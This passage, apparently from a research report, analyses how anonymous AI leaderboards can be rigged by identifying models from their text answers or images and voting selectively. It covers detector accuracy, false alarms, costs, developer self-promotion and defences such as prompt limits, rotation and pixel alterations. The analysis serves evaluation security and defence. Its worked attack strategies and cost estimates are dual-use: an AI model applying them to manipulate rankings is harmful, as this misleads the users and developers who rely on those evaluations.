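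Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with 47,703 votes. If it had won exactly half of those battles, 3,127 added wins would have raised its win rate to 53.1%, a gain of about 21 rating points. The real gain would be somewhat different, because a model in fifth place wins more than half of its battles and Arena weights its votes, but a gain of about that size was enough to decide the order at the top of the leaderboard.

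LLaMA 13B, in last place, needed 381 added votes to rise four places, about an eighth of the 3,127 that Claude needed to do the same. LLaMA had only 2,443 votes to begin with, so each new one counted for more. It also usually lost, and an unexpected win moves a score further than an expected one. Closer scores at the bottom of the ranking don't explain the difference, since LLaMA's added votes came to 15.6% of its existing votes and Claude's to only 6.6%. Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models needed, on average, about 30% as many votes as high-ranked ones to move up a few places.

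The move from last place to 125th matters mainly because new models can also have few votes, and they may be near the top. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a public model onto the leaderboard once its rating is stable and it has at least 1,000 votes, though it says that most have more. For an evenly matched model with exactly 1,000 votes, about 20 extra wins would add seven points.

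Huang and colleagues also compared four options for the attacker when the target model was absent, which were to abstain, vote for one of the two models at random, call a tie, or mark both answers as bad. The number of interactions needed to take Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place ranged from 192,000 to 206,000 across the four options, and none was consistently better than the others. An attacker could therefore make their voting record look more normal without slowing the attack much, which is a problem for any defence that relies on spotting people who vote only for one model.

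The simulation left out several things that would make a real attack harder. Honest visitors cast no new votes while it ran, although on the live site their votes would keep diluting the attacker's. The main results also assume that a single user can vote without limit, but Arena already had bot detection and voting limits in 2024, as the researchers acknowledge. They also propose a statistical test for dishonest voters and a formula for the cost of an attack when accounts and votes have a price. The figures of 696 and 3,127 votes are best read as estimates of how many votes it would take to move a model's rank under these assumptions, and they leave open whether anyone could cast that many on the live site.

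The leaderboard has also grown. The average model now has nearly as many votes as Claude had in the simulation, so gaining a given number of points probably still takes about as many votes. But if a target appears in only one battle in 150, as on the live site in 2026, an attacker would need about 104,000 interactions, more than twice as many as in the simulation, to encounter it 696 times.

### False alarms

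A detector that is right 95% of the time is less reliable on Arena than it sounds, because most of the answers it judges come from models other than the target. With 129 models and even sampling, the target is in 2/129 of all battles, or about 1.6%. If the detector errs on 5% of answers, whichever model wrote them, the results in 10,000 battles would be as follows.

| | Target present | Target absent |
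|---|---|---|
| All battles | 155 | 9,845 |
| Detector reports the target | 147 | 960 |
| Detector reports nothing | 8 | 8,885 |

The figure of 960 comes from the 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) that the detector wrongly flags at least one of two answers. There would be between six and seven false alarms for every true hit, so only 13% of the attacker's votes would go to the right model. With 300 models, there would be about 15 false alarms per hit.

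The attack would still work if the detector sometimes mistook another model for the target. The attacker would then vote for that model over its opponent, and neither would be the target. If these mistakes were spread evenly across the other models, those models would gain about as often as they lost, and the target's position would hardly change on average. But the mistakes are unlikely to be even, because a detector will most often confuse the target with models that write like it. Some of the mistaken votes would therefore go to closely related models, which may be the ones the target needs to overtake.

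The effect on the number of votes is more certain. Over the 45,000 interactions that took the second-ranked model to first place, a detector with this error rate would raise more than 4,000 false alarms, so the attacker would cast about 5,000 votes instead of 696. Each extra vote would give the site another chance to notice something odd, and the attacker would reach any voting limits sooner.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the detector's accuracy matters. They repeated the simulation for LLaMA 13B at three levels of accuracy and recorded what it took to raise the model 50 places.

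| Detector accuracy | Votes | Interactions | Votes per 100 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,246 | 80,000 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 1,304 | 85,000 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1,383 | 100,000 | 1.4 |

They concluded that an imperfect detector is good enough, since the number of votes rose by only about 150 when accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. This is reasonable evidence about the attacker's chance of success, but it doesn't settle the question of false alarms. The last column of the table shows that the votes stay close to 1.6% of interactions, the share of battles that contain the target. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of other models' answers would lead the attacker to vote in about a fifth of all battles, or nearly 20,000 times in 100,000 interactions, but the table lists only 1,383 votes. Either the simulated detector could miss the target but never mistake another model for it, or the researchers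 counted only the votes in battles where the target was present. In both cases, the ablation measures the effect of missed targets and provides little evidence about the effect of false alarms.

An attacker can reduce false alarms by being stricter. A logistic regression gives a probability, and nothing obliges the attacker to act whenever it passes 50%. If a higher threshold cut the false alarms to 1% of answers and still caught 80% of the target's, 10,000 battles would bring 124 hits and 196 false alarms, fewer than two for each hit. The price is that the attacker misses more battles with the target and needs more interactions. (These rates are only an illustration. Whether a detector can reach them depends on how far apart the models' answers really are.)

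The attack stops working if identification fails too often. Min and colleagues tested an attacker who could not identify the models in a set share of battles. When that share reached one half, target-only voting no longer raised the target's rank, whether the attacker called a tie or voted at random when the target wasn't recognised. Their set-up differs from that of Huang and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that lowering a detector's accuracy from 95% to 90% makes little difference, but that a defence that left attackers guessing half the time would be worth having.

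### A developer promoting its own model

The detectors described so far suit an outsider, who knows the target only from its answers. A company that wants to promote its own model has better ways to identify it. As Huang and colleagues point out, the company may have a record of every answer its servers have produced, which it could compare with the answers in a battle. It could also add a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to the model's text. Neither method relies on a stylistic fingerprint, so hiding the model's style would not prevent either. The researchers therefore think a company could vote for its own model far more easily than against a competitor's.

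Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested a detector of this insider kind a month before the larger study came out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then chooses one, and the company that runs the model can see those probabilities. The detector checks whether each token in an answer was among the target model's likely choices at that point. If enough of them were, it classifies the answer as the target's.

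The study tested the detector on a public set of 55,000 Arena votes, with three small open models as targets. The detector recognised between 91% and 100% of the targets' answers and correctly rejected between 87% and 90% of the others. The dataset has 64 models, so if they were sampled evenly, a target would appear in about 3% of battles. At the rates above, the detector would then raise six to eight false alarms for every hit. This is close to the estimate for the simpler detectors, even though the insider knows much more about the target. The detector does better on longer answers.

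Zhao and colleagues then assumed that an attacker had cast 10% of the votes. Mistral 7B rose from 36th place to 29th, and Llama 2 7B from 21st to 17th. With 1% of the votes, Llama 2 7B fell two places, so noise in a dataset this size may hide the effect of a small attack. Careless voting did comparable damage. When the researchers made 10% of the votes random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Control of a tenth of all votes is a demanding assumption, which the researchers justify by arguing that a new model appears in battles more often than others.

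They had some evidence for this. On 13 October 2024 they used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site, and voted "tie" every time to avoid affecting the ranking. Two models in the Yi-Lightning family, which became public two days later, wrote a fifth of the answers. Each wrote about 10%, so each must have been in roughly 20% of the battles. One hundred battles is a small sample, but a model with an ordinary share would have been in only two or three of them.

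Such a boost makes false alarms a much smaller share of detections. If the target is in 20% of battles, a detector with a 5% error rate gets 1,900 hits and 780 false alarms in 10,000 battles. Most of the attacker's votes then go to the right model, and casting 696 of them takes fewer than 4,000 interactions. A company knows when its new model will be on the site, which is also when the model has the fewest votes. A ranking is therefore easiest to move in the first days after a launch, which is probably also when most people look at it.

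### The trouble with using a prompt twice

The per-prompt detectors are cheap only because the attacker reuses each one many times. Spreading 45,000 interactions over 200 prompts means sending each prompt 225 times, and 206,000 interactions would mean sending each one more than 1,000 times. Ordinary visitors rarely send the same text that often, except for greetings and a few popular test questions.

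Arena already limits the influence of repeated prompts. In 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues, the limit applied to the most common 0.1% of prompts. In July 2025 Arena widened it to the most common 0.5%. It now keeps a limited number of votes for each of those prompts and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes. The rule is meant to stop repetitive conversations from distorting the scores, but it would very likely also cover a prompt that an attacker had sent hundreds of times, and most of the votes cast with that prompt would then have no effect.

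Huang and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which the site rejects previously used prompts or gives them less weight. The attacker would then need a new prompt and a newly trained detector for each interaction. At $2.20 per prompt, moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000 instead of $440, and moving from fifth to first about $450,000. These sums might deter a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company that expects a top rank to bring in customers.

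The estimate holds only if each prompt needs its own detector. Sun and colleagues' classifier worked well on unfamiliar prompts, although it only had to distinguish four small models. An attacker could train such a detector once and send a different prompt every time.

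## InterPol: telling similar models apart on new prompts

A detector that works on any prompt would get around Arena's limits on repeated prompts, but it would have to handle changing subjects and separate models that may write alike, such as two versions from one developer or two competitors with adjacent ranks. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) presents a detector designed for this problem. Given two answers to an unfamiliar prompt, one of them from the target model, it picked the target's answer 95.1% of the time on average.

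Other studies also show that models from the same family are hard to tell apart. The classifier built by Modarres and colleagues was right between 61.4% and 72.1% of the time when choosing between two Llama models, compared with 50% by chance. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 were the hardest pair. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a logistic regression identified the right model family for 80.4% of outputs but the right individual model for only 49.6%. New prompts had a smaller effect in the tests by Modarres and colleagues, lowering accuracy by about five or six points when they came from a source missing from the training data.

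### Training on near-imitations

If the other answers in the training data all look very different from the target model's, a detector can succeed by relying on a crude feature such as length. It learns finer distinctions from answers that closely resemble the target's. Cho and Kim produce such answers themselves instead of paying for more from commercial models.

They start with Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and train a copy of it to imitate the target's answers to 1,000 prompts. They then blend the copy with the original Phi-4-mini. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the blend sets each one to

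blended weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × copy's weight

Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the original and 0.28 in the copy. With α = 0.5 it becomes 0.24, and with α = 0.75 it becomes 0.26. A higher α should therefore give answers closer to the target's. To check this, the researchers measured each blend's perplexity on GPT-4o's real answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words at each step, so a lower value means better prediction. It fell steadily from 2.11 for the original to 1.67 for the full copy.

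The detector is a separate language model with about three billion parameters, already adapted to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For each training prompt, it receives the target's answer, a blend's answer, and the answer from another real model that is closest in meaning to the target's. Training pushes the target's score above the blend's, and the blend's above the other model's.

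The penalty for each comparison is −log(1 / (1 + e^−gap)), where the gap is the score of the answer that should rank higher minus the score of the other. A gap of 2 gives a penalty of 0.13, and a gap of −2 gives 2.13. This is the Bradley-Terry calculation again, with the target's answer counted as the winner of every battle.

Training moves from easy examples to hard ones. The first round uses blends with α = 0.5, and the second uses closer imitations with α = 0.75. If the detector still prefers the other model's answer on a prompt, it trains on only the two real answers for that prompt, without the blend.

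The imitations account for most of the method's advantage. Without them, the detector averaged 86.3% over three targets. Adding them raised this to 93.5%, and the second round brought it to 95.1%. Choosing the most similar rival answer instead of a random one added less than a percentage point.

### Results on Arena prompts

Cho and Kim took 1,400 English prompts from Arena's public data and collected answers from 12 models, two from each of six families. They trained the detector on 1,000 prompts, used 200 to choose its best version and tested it on the last 200. Each test paired the target's answer with another model's answer to the same prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. There were 2,200 pairs per target.

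| Target | Bag-of-words | Neural classifier | Prompted chatbot | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 89.8% | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 90.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |

The neural classifier is DeBERTa, a text model that the researchers trained to identify which of the 12 models wrote an answer. The prompted chatbot is Gemma 2 27B, which received a few labelled examples and no further training. InterPol was the most accurate for all three targets, but it beat the neural classifier by only one point for GPT-4o.

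Bag-of-words did much worse here than in the study by Huang and colleagues. There it was right at least 92% of the time, but each detector handled only one prompt. In this test, one set of word weights, learned from 1,000 examples, had to work for recipes, tax questions and computer code. The test was easier in one respect, because the detector always had two answers to compare. More training data would probably help, since Sun and colleagues' simple word classifier did well on varied prompts when trained on 10,000 answers from each model.

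The method clearly recognises Gemini well among the models compared, but the perfect score probably overstates how well. In a later check of whether sampling settings matter, also with 2,200 pairs, Cho and Kim report 94.6% for Gemini under the original settings and 94.9% with more random sampling.

InterPol also worked when its training prompts came from a different source than the test prompts. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions written by a language model, it scored 86.8% for GPT-4o, 94.0% for Gemini and 92.2% for Claude on Arena prompts, between two and six points below the main results. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the target, InterPol scored 96.0% and bag-of-words 79.7%.

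InterPol weakens the argument that banning repeated prompts would make an attack expensive. Huang and colleagues assumed a new detector for every interaction when they estimated a cost of $99,000, but InterPol needs only one per target. The extra training takes under an hour and costs about $1.14. Cho and Kim paid $2.44 for 750 answers from their three targets. At that rate, 1,000 answers from each of 300 models would cost just under $1,000.

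### Siblings and close rivals

The results for models from the same family are more mixed than the averages.

| Target and sibling | Bag-of-words | Neural classifier | Prompted chatbot | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 59.0% | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 81.8% | 75.0% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 | 63.5% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 91.5% |

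InterPol was wrong about one pair in four when telling GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini, though Cho and Kim cite the two as an example of closely related models that a detector can reliably separate. Gemma did considerably better with a few examples in its prompt. InterPol did equally poorly against Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, so a shared developer isn't the only cause of its errors.

The researchers used the leaderboard of 21 November 2025 to choose rivals of similar rank. They added five highly ranked models whose scores were within 12 points of one another: GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They then tested each target against these five and the other two targets.

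| Target | Bag-of-words | Neural classifier | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 76.6% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.2% | 88.2% | 98.9% |

InterPol recognised GPT-4o and Claude better among these rivals than among the original 11 models, so models with similar ranks can have different styles. Gemini was the exception. InterPol separated it from DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.5% of pairs and from GLM-4.6 in only 58.0%, not much better than guessing.

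Gemini's poor result is partly due to its detector rather than a lack of a fingerprint. The Gemini detector separated Gemini from GPT-4o 82.5% of the time, but the GPT-4o detector did so 98.5% of the time. An attacker who knows that a battle is between those two needs to recognise only one of them. The study included no detector for GLM-4.6, so the same check isn't possible for that model, and its answers may really be hard to tell from Gemini's.

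Detectors were also less accurate against rivals missing from their training data. Cho and Kim's detectors averaged 92.9% accuracy against the seven close rivals used in training and 85.4% against nine other models. An attacker on Arena would constantly meet new models, including unreleased ones whose answers nobody outside the developer can collect for training.

### When the target is absent

In every pair of the main test, one answer came from the target, so the detector only had to pick the answer that looked more like the target's, even if neither looked much like it. An accuracy of 95% on this task is weak evidence of how many false alarms the detector would raise on Arena, where the target is usually absent.

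The study's AUROC figures are closer to an answer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the target scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from another model, including answers to different prompts. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. InterPol's AUROC on Arena prompts was 0.920 for GPT-4o, 0.979 for Gemini and 0.976 for Claude. Gemini's value is below 1 despite its perfect accuracy because some of its answers scored lower than other models' answers to other prompts.

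These values allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms the detector would raise for each correct detection. Suppose that the scores of the target's answers and of other models' answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the attacker sets the threshold so that only 1% of other models' answers pass. The detector would then catch about 37% of GPT-4o's answers, 71% of Gemini's and 68% of Claude's. If each target appears in one battle in 150, 10,000 battles would produce about 200 false alarms, compared with 24 correct detections for GPT-4o or about 47 for Gemini. That is roughly eight false alarms per correct detection for GPT-4o and four for Gemini and Claude.

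For the nine unfamiliar models, AUROC averaged only 0.814. By the same calculation, the detector would catch 14% of the target's answers, with about 20 false alarms for each hit. The calculation assumes bell curves, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They still suggest that a detector trained against a dozen models would perform much worse than its accuracy implies on a site with hundreds. Training it against more models would help, but would require collecting their answers.

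### What better recognition saves

Cho and Kim also simulated attacks on the ranking, using about 140,000 battles that LMArena (2025) released in July. The attacker tried to raise the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o from fifth place. The table shows how many interactions each detector needed.

| Detector | Fifth to first | Fifth to third |
|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 73,600 | 18,200 |
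| Bag-of-words | 52,300 | 11,600 |
| Prompted chatbot | 48,300 | 14,300 |
| Neural classifier | 48,100 | 14,300 |
| InterPol | 45,800 | 12,800 |

InterPol needed 38% fewer interactions to reach first place than a detector that only counts characters, but only 5% fewer than the ordinary neural classifier. For a smaller rise in the rankings, bag-of-words needed fewer interactions than InterPol despite being less accurate, so chance differences between runs can be larger than 5%.

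A better detector would only slightly reduce the number of interactions the attacker needs. In the simulation, the attacker loses a battle when the target is present and the detector misses it. InterPol was 95.1% accurate, so even a perfect detector would have reduced the total only from 45,800 to about 43,600.

The simulated attacker tries to identify the target only when it is present, so the simulation does not measure false alarms. All five detectors, including the one that counts characters, needed between 1,618 and 1,634 votes to reach first place. On a real site, such a crude detector would often mistake other models for the target, and the attacker would cast many more votes. The gap between good and bad detectors is therefore probably larger in practice than the table shows.

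Changing the voting strategy reduced the number of interactions by far more. In the second strategy, a limited form of omnipresent voting, the attacker also votes against models ranked up to three places above the target, even in battles without the target. This cut the interactions needed to take ChatGPT-4o to first place from 45,800 to 14,600, and for OpenAI's o3, which started fourth, from 49,300 to 14,400. The attacker would need to recognise each of those rivals as well as the target, and the rivals change as the target climbs.

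One reason for the saving is that lowering a highly ranked model took fewer votes than raising the model just below it. This held for all four neighbouring pairs in the top five.

| Neighbouring places | Votes to lower the upper model | Votes to raise the lower model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 11 | 165 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 13 | 25 |
| 3rd and 4th | 52 | 466 |
| 4th and 5th | 5 | 37 |

Top models win most of their battles, so an added loss moves their scores further than an added win. That alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 15 to 1, and differences in the models' existing vote totals probably matter too.

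### Inherited fingerprints

A detector can also fail because one model has taken on another's style, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Desai and colleagues found that their three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of the three, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two versions before K3.

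This fits Anthropic's reports that both companies distilled Claude but doesn't prove them, because a detector that doesn't recognise a model may name a better-known developer instead. The detectors' explanations make that less likely for these two models. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude, and they found Claude's traits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. For most other open models that they attributed to Claude, they cited few traits specific to Claude.

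A distilled model can still be told apart from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on three teacher–student pairs and told them apart with 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Ko and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher from its writing, and their method succeeded for every distilled model they tried. These results are compatible because a student can resemble its teacher more than any other candidate and still differ from it. An attacker's Claude detector might well misclassify Kimi K3 as Claude if it was trained without examples of Kimi K3, and adding such examples should reduce the error.

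A model can also pick up another's style mid-conversation, without any training. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied resellers that let a customer's chosen model write the first part of a conversation and then secretly switch to a cheaper one. In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote four answers and another model wrote the fifth. A classifier then judged whether Sonnet had written the fifth, using a threshold that rejected about 5% of Sonnet's own answers. The table shows how often it rejected the other model's answer.

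| Model replacing Sonnet | In its own conversation | After four answers by Sonnet | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |

Retraining on conversations that one model had started and another had continued did not improve detection of MiniMax, which was not among the models in the training data. The drop in detection also depended on which model wrote the first part. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote it, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

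Across ten pairs of models, when one model took over a conversation from another, the classifier's odds that the earlier model had written the new answer rose by a factor of about 680. Tian traced this to the style of the earlier answers. Restating them in a third party's words removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the new answer more like that model's. Copying explained little of the effect, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared earlier in the conversation.

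This could happen in some Arena battles. After a vote, a visitor can continue the conversation, and the site gives the next two models the winning answer as context. According to LMArena, about 30% of votes in the July 2025 data came from such later rounds. Arena now also starts battles in the middle of direct chats, and these begin with another model's answers too. If the target wrote the earlier answers, both new models may sound like it. In Tian's test, the share of Haiku answers that passed for Sonnet's rose from 13% to 46%. The effect may be weaker on Arena, because a second round can follow just one earlier answer, compared with four in Tian's test.

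An attacker can avoid inherited style by starting a new conversation for every battle, and Cho and Kim tested InterPol only on single-prompt conversations. Inherited style is therefore a weak protection against rigging. It matters more to researchers identifying which model wrote an answer in a later round, for instance to study whether voters recognise their favourites.

Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the suspected model several times and check whether the doubtful answer stands out from the new ones. With four new answers for each turn, the test detected 81% of substitutes after four turns and wrongly flagged the genuine model in 5.6% of conversations. But many battles have only one turn, and from a single turn, a test with four new answers and a 5% error rate can detect at most 25% of substitutes.

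## Image leaderboards: recognising a model from its pictures

Image leaderboards use the same kind of blind vote as text leaderboards, with voters comparing two pictures made from one written prompt. The main difference is that voters can't always choose the prompt. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, note that some voting sites let users write prompts and others supply them. Artificial Analysis supplies them, so a voter there can't ask a model for its name or keep sending a prompt that a detector works well on.

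Two studies by largely the same researchers tested whether the pictures reveal the models anyway. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (Naseh, Suri and colleagues, October 2025) matched pictures to the correct model out of 19 about 87% of the time, compared with 5.3% by chance. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) reached 91% with 22 models, compared with 4.5% by chance. The second study later appeared at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, as *When Anonymity Breaks* (2026).

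Both studies used 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis. The researchers generated the pictures themselves, more than 150,000 in the first study and 184,800 in the second (30 per model for each prompt). They used the leaderboard's generation settings where these were public, but did not test pictures from live battles.

### Averaging a model's pictures

A prompt leaves much of a picture open, including the composition, the colours and the texture. Each model tends to fill these gaps in its own way, so its pictures for one prompt usually resemble one another more than they resemble other models' pictures. The method uses this in four steps:

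1. Send the leaderboard's prompt to every candidate model several times, to get reference pictures.
2. Use an image encoder to turn each reference picture into an embedding, here a list of numbers that reflects the picture's content and style.
3. Average the embeddings of each model's pictures.
4. Turn the unknown picture into an embedding and name the model with the nearest average.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If model A's average is (3, 2), model B's is (7, 5) and the unknown picture is at (4, 2), then it is 1 unit from A's average and about 4.2 from B's, so the method's guess is A. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

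The method needs few reference pictures. Naseh and colleagues found in January that one picture per model gave 62% accuracy, five gave about 85%, and ten did nearly as well as thirty. Accuracy also rose from 84.1% with OpenAI's original CLIP encoder to 90.9% with a larger, newer one. This difference may explain part of the improvement over the October result.

In October, Naseh and colleagues found that the method rarely confused closely related models. It mistook the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for each other about 3% of the time, and two versions of FLUX.1 about 3.8% of the time.

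These results may not hold for the current top models. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists 165 models, the newest from September 2026, and the highest-ranked model from the two studies, GPT Image 1, is 36th. A longer list also contains more near-copies, such as five quality settings of one Ideogram model.

### Easy and hard prompts

To learn which prompts reveal which model made a picture, the researchers found each picture's nearest neighbour among all the models' pictures for the same prompt. A model counts as separable if a large enough share of its pictures have a nearest neighbour from the same model. The prompt's distinguishability score is the share of models that are separable, so a score of 1 means every model is separable.

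Naseh and colleagues applied this score in January to prompts from 920 subject groups, using over two million pictures from 11 models. The models were easy to tell apart on prompts for oil paintings and anime portraits, and harder on prompts for city streets, landscapes and logos. One hard prompt was for an instant-tea logo on a white background, and the same model produced quite different designs each time. An easy one was for a foggy winter lake in a named painter's style, which each model painted much the same way each time.

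In the text tests by Modarres and colleagues, requests that gave models fewer choices, such as rewriting, made them harder to identify. Specifying a painting style also limits an image model's choices, but it seems to make each model's pictures more consistent without making different models' pictures alike.

A voter who can choose the prompt has an even easier task. With 30 prompts that scored 1, the January study identified every picture correctly. That result is nearly true by definition, since the score already measures whether each model's pictures group together. The October test is better evidence because it used new pictures for five such prompts, and the method still identified the right model about 99% of the time.

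### Recognising a single target

Naseh and colleagues report 99.2% accuracy in the January study on the simpler task of deciding whether a picture came from one target model. But a detector that always answered "no" would score 95.5%, because only one picture in 22 comes from the target.

The 99.2% is the earlier 91% in another form. Suppose each of the 22 models makes 1,000 pictures. The method identifies about 910 of the target model's pictures and misses 90. Each missed picture is a false alarm for some other model, so the average model also gets about 90 false alarms. That makes about 180 errors in 22,000 decisions, or 0.8%.

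Still, one false alarm for every ten hits is far better than the six or seven false alarms per hit estimated earlier for a text detector with 95% accuracy. The picture method compares all the candidates and names only one, while the text detector judges each answer against a fixed threshold. The advantage depends on having reference pictures from every model, which is impossible for unreleased ones, so the method would assign an unreleased model's picture to the nearest known model.

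The researchers also tested an attacker who can generate pictures only with the target model and accepts any picture close enough to the target's average. At one threshold, the attacker caught 65% of the target's pictures and wrongly accepted 6% of the others, or about two false alarms per hit among 22 models. Overall accuracy was 92.6%, lower than it would be if the attacker always answered "no".

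Detection rates varied widely between models. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of other models' pictures, the detector identified 97% of SDXL Turbo's pictures and 92% of GPT Image 1's, but only 9% of Qwen-Image's.

### What rotating prompts would achieve

Suri and colleagues proposed that leaderboards use large pools of machine-written prompts and retire each prompt after limited use. They were concerned with developers who train a model to respond to certain prompts in a recognisable way. Rotation makes this harder because developers can't predict the prompts. Artificial Analysis now refreshes its prompts every month, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

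Naseh and colleagues' January study shows how rotation would affect other attackers. The researchers trained three classifiers on 44,000 pictures made from other prompts, then tested them on the 280 leaderboard prompts. They also tested two older methods that look for noise or frequency patterns.

| Method | Accuracy (22 models, chance 4.5%) |
|---|---|
| Nearest average | 90.9% |
| Classifier trained on pictures | 54.9% |
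| Classifier trained on picture embeddings | 43.0% |
| Classifier trained on picture and text embeddings | 42.5% |
| Noise patterns | 24.4% |
| Frequency patterns | 11.8% |

New prompts were a serious problem for the trained classifiers, but they make little difference to the averaging method, which generates fresh reference pictures for each prompt. For this reason, Naseh and colleagues had already concluded in October that rotating prompts offers limited protection.

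Rotating the prompts raises the cost of the averaging method. Naseh and colleagues put the cost of one picture from every commercial model at $1.08, so five from each cost $5.40. With a fixed set of 280 prompts, an attacker could keep the reference pictures and would spend about $1,500 in total. If each battle used a new prompt, 10,000 battles would cost $54,000. Monthly rotation falls between these two cases, since an attacker can reuse the pictures until the site retires the prompt. At the prices on the current leaderboard, five pictures from each of the roughly 150 models with a listed price would cost about $34 per prompt.

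A newer classifier may avoid even this burden. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, divided pictures into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, classified each square and combined the results. With 750 training pictures per model and no access to the prompt, their classifier identified 25 models with 98.9% accuracy and another set of 27 with 95.0%. The second set came from many sources, with varied prompts and settings.

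The small squares probably explain much of the difference from the January classifiers. In a test with less training data, Livne and colleagues got 51.7% when the classifier read whole pictures and 98.6% when it read small squares. Their classifier also adapts fairly well to new models. They trained it on 17 models, then retrained only its last layer to add ten more, and it identified pictures by the new ones 85.1% of the time. Rotating prompts would be a weak defence against a detector like this.

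A site could instead choose prompts on which the models are hard to tell apart, but voters might then have little to compare. Artificial Analysis does nearly the opposite, since it considers retiring a prompt when the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance.

Identifying a model is also of little use without a vote. Artificial Analysis invited the public to vote when it launched its image arena, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. But its ratings now use only votes from private evaluators it has screened.

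### Altering the pictures

Naseh and colleagues also tested a defence in the January study, in which the site makes small changes to a picture's pixels before showing it, to move its embedding away from those of the model's other pictures. The site first finds the picture with the least similar embedding among those other models made for the same prompt. It then adjusts the pixels step by step, moving the embedding towards that picture's and away from the original. This resembles rewriting text answers to hide their style, except that the changes are meant to be invisible.

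The site doesn't know which encoder an attacker will use, so the researchers optimised the changes against several encoders and tested them on a different one. They limited how far any colour value could change, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a colour value | Model correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 8 | 46% |

Even the strongest version left identification about ten times as accurate as chance. The example pictures show more visible flaws as the limit rises, but the researchers gave no numerical measure of the loss in quality and did not ask voters to compare altered pictures with the originals. This is a serious gap, because leaderboard voters choose the picture that looks better. If the changes damaged some models' pictures more than others', they could alter the ranking they were meant to protect.

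The paper is inconsistent about whether an attacker could undo the changes. Its discussion says that standard noise removal can often reverse them, but its own test found no sign of this. With the smallest changes, adding random noise lowered identification from 75% to 69%, and a more computationally demanding clean-up method lowered it to 72%. The test used only 100 pictures, so these differences could be due to chance. Other methods might still help an attacker.

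### Do voters like what gives a model away?

In October, Naseh and colleagues argued that the visual features that make models competitive are the same ones that identify them. If so, a site could not hide a model's identity without also hiding what voters are supposed to judge. Their results support part of this. Before computing embeddings, they shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail, and they still identified the model behind 87% of the pictures. Broad features that a voter can see are therefore enough to identify many models.

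Fine texture can also identify a model. Livne and colleagues found that their classifier still worked after they removed the broad shapes and shading from pictures, but failed when they removed the fine texture. They then added the fine texture from one model's picture to a real photograph, a plain grey image or another model's picture. The stronger they made the added texture, the more often the classifier named the model that the texture came from. This still worked, though less well, after they scrambled the texture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Voters are unlikely to prefer a picture because of this texture.

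Fine texture isn't essential for identifying a model either. *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, an earlier study of 12 image models, reports that altering fine detail only slightly reduced the accuracy of identifying which model made an image. To keep models anonymous, a site would probably have to disguise both the texture and the visible style.

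Voters' ratings also give little support to the October claim. The table lists some current ratings from Artificial Analysis alongside the January results for recognising each model as a single target.

| Model | Voters' rating | Recognition accuracy ("no" every time: 95.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 1010 | 99.8% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 890 | 97.9% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 841 | 97.8% |
| DALL·E 3 HD | 774 | 99.9% |
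| Stable Diffusion XL | 677 | 99.1% |
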